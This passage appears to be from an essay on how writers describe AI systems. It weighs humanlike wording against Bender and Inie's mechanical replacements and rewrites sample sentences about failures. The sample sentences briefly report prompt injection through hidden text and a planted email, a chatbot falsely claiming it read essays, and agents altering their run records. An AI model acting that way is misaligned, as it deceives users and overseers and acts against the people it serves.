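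Talking with an AI system may have even stronger effects. According to Freire and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers noticed during early tests of a voice mode that some users seemed attached to it, making remarks such as "This is our last day together". None of this shows how readers respond when a newspaper writes that a chatbot "thinks".

Researchers sometimes treat describing AI in human terms and seeing it as human as the same thing. In an early version of their paper, Ibrahim and Cheng cite Inie and colleagues to support a link between seeing AI as human and trusting it too much. Inie and colleagues discuss that worry, but their own experiment varied only how AI was described and found no overall effect on trust.

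The difference between how a chatbot is described and how it presents itself matters for remedies. An editor can delete "ChatGPT thinks" from an article, but the reader will still find a friendly chatbot that calls itself "I" when she opens the app. To compare the effects of description and interface, researchers could build one chatbot with a humanlike interface and another with a plain one, then describe each in human terms to some users and in mechanical terms to others.

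### Bender and Inie's replacements

Bender and Inie (2026) turn McDermott's warning about wishful names into practical advice in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They tell writers to describe what people build and use a system to do, and to make people the ones who act. The advice draws on a paper they wrote with Peter Zukerman, which sorts human wording for AI into eight categories. Glessmer (2026) summarises that paper and lists some further replacements in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on “De-anthropomorphizing “AI*.

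| Category | Human wording | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | "artificial intelligence" | "probabilistic automation" |
| Products of thinking | "the model shows bias" | "the model reflects bias" |
| Emotion | "ChatGPT struggles" | None, since they hold that computers have no emotions |
| Communication | "answer" | "output" |
| Agency | "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" |
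| Human roles | "tutor", "co-creator" | Words for a tool or product and its function |
| Names and pronouns | "who's right?" | "is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphors | "the model consumes data" | "data is used in setting model weights" |

Some of these replacements are easy improvements. A reader of "Is the machine output correct?" knows what to check. "The students used ChatGPT" makes it clear who did the work, though it omits that ChatGPT helped them. The replacement for "consumes data" breaks Bender and Inie's rule because it leaves out the people who set the weights. "Developers use data to set the model's weights" would follow the rule.

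Bender and Inie admit that their replacements can be clunky and longer than the originals. They don't think this is necessarily bad, because it makes writers stop and consider what the technology does. They also accept that "probabilistic automation" doesn't fit everything sold as AI, and they invite better suggestions.

### Five failures rewritten

The sentences in the left column below describe failures in ordinary human terms. Those in the middle column apply Bender and Inie's list and general advice.

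| Human wording | Rewritten | Words before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant tricked the model into approving him. | The applicant used hidden text to make the system output "approve". | 8, 11 |
| ChatGPT lied about reading her essays. | ChatGPT output a false statement that it had read her essays. | 6, 11 |
| The chatbot hallucinated a court decision. | The conversation simulator produced an undesirable output. | 6, 7 |
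| The AI agent fell for a planted email and sent the user's resignation. | After processing a planted email, the probabilistic, unverified software manipulator sent the user's resignation. | 13, 14 |
| The agents believed that the scorer would check their methods. | The systems' outputs repeatedly described a check that OpenAI hadn't built. | 10, 11 |

The rewritten CV sentence is better for most purposes. It is three words longer, but it keeps the applicant's intention and adds his method. Unlike "tricked", it doesn't imply that the approval was a failure, so a careful writer might add that the applicant wasn't qualified.

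The sentence about the essays also improves without "lied", which implies that ChatGPT knew the truth and meant to hide it. A writer can report that the statement was false without settling whether that is so.

"Undesirable output" is much worse than "hallucinated" because it could also describe an insult, a bomb recipe or a reply in the wrong language, and a lawyer needs to know that the court decision doesn't exist. "The chatbot cited a court decision that doesn't exist" is clearer than either and avoids the metaphor, although Bender and Inie might object to "cited".

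In the sentence about the resignation, "fell for" is easy to drop, but "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" would make most readers pause. Bender and Inie chose that phrase partly for its unpleasant acronym. "Manipulator" can also mean someone who controls others by devious means, so the replacement has its own human connotation. "AI agent" at least gives readers a term to search for.

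The last rewrite is accurate but doesn't connect the imagined check with the agents' efforts to alter their run records. Adding "and they acted as if it existed" would restore the connection, but that phrase is close to what an interpretivist means by "believed".

The rewriting works best when it states the specific output and how someone produced it, and worst when it replaces a familiar word with a more general one.

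### When mechanical wording misleads

Replacement terms can be as misleading as the human ones. Freire and colleagues note that the proposed alternatives to "hallucination", which include "confabulation" and "mirage", also rely on metaphors. Some researchers wanted to replace "digital twin", a term for a system that imitates a particular person, with "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind". Others objected that the new term still overstates how psychologically similar such systems are to the person. Comparing a language model to a library avoids suggesting that it has a mind, but can mislead because a library doesn't combine its books into new text.

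Mackiewicz told Draisey that strict rules about which words to use with AI are flawed, because the same verb can personify a system in one context but not in another. She advises writers to think about how their audience will understand them. Her co-author, Aune, likes to say "output text" to stress that AI is a tool, so the two researchers draw slightly different lessons from their results.

Giving up human words altogether would also make these systems harder to use. A writer on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2024) observes that words like "know" and "infer" help people write effective prompts, anticipate what a chatbot will do and describe its errors. The writer also warns that saying we don't mean these words literally doesn't explain what we do mean by them. Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand if writers make clear that they are comparing functions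 and not claiming that a system has a human-like mind.

Mechanical words can also make a system seem more passive than it is. Bender and Inie replace "goal" with "success condition". But many of the Hugging Face agents kept working even though they could already meet the scorer's success condition. To explain why, a writer has to distinguish what the scorer rewarded from what the agents were trying to achieve, and using "success condition" for both hides the difference.

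The word "tool" can cause a similar problem. A manager who hears that her firm has bought an email tool may not ask what it can do while nobody is using it. If AI has a kind of agency, as Shevlin argues, wording that omits this agency is inaccurate as well as unhelpful. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" as a compromise. It describes a system that can pursue goals with some independence, though people set those goals and limit its use.

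Experiments that measure only whether human wording increases trust can't detect this kind of mistake. Lower trust is an improvement if readers expected too much of a system, but not if they expected too little. A better test would compare what readers predict with what the system does. The riddle experiments provide suitable data, because Claude Opus 4.6 did far better on genuine riddles than on altered ones. Researchers could tell one group that the model is "good at" riddles, another that it is "good for" solving riddles, as Bender and Inie recommend, and a third that it often outputs a famous riddle's answer when the question has changed. Each group would then estimate the model's scores on genuine and altered riddles. The third group would probably make the best estimates because its description gives more information, but a writer could give the same information in human words.
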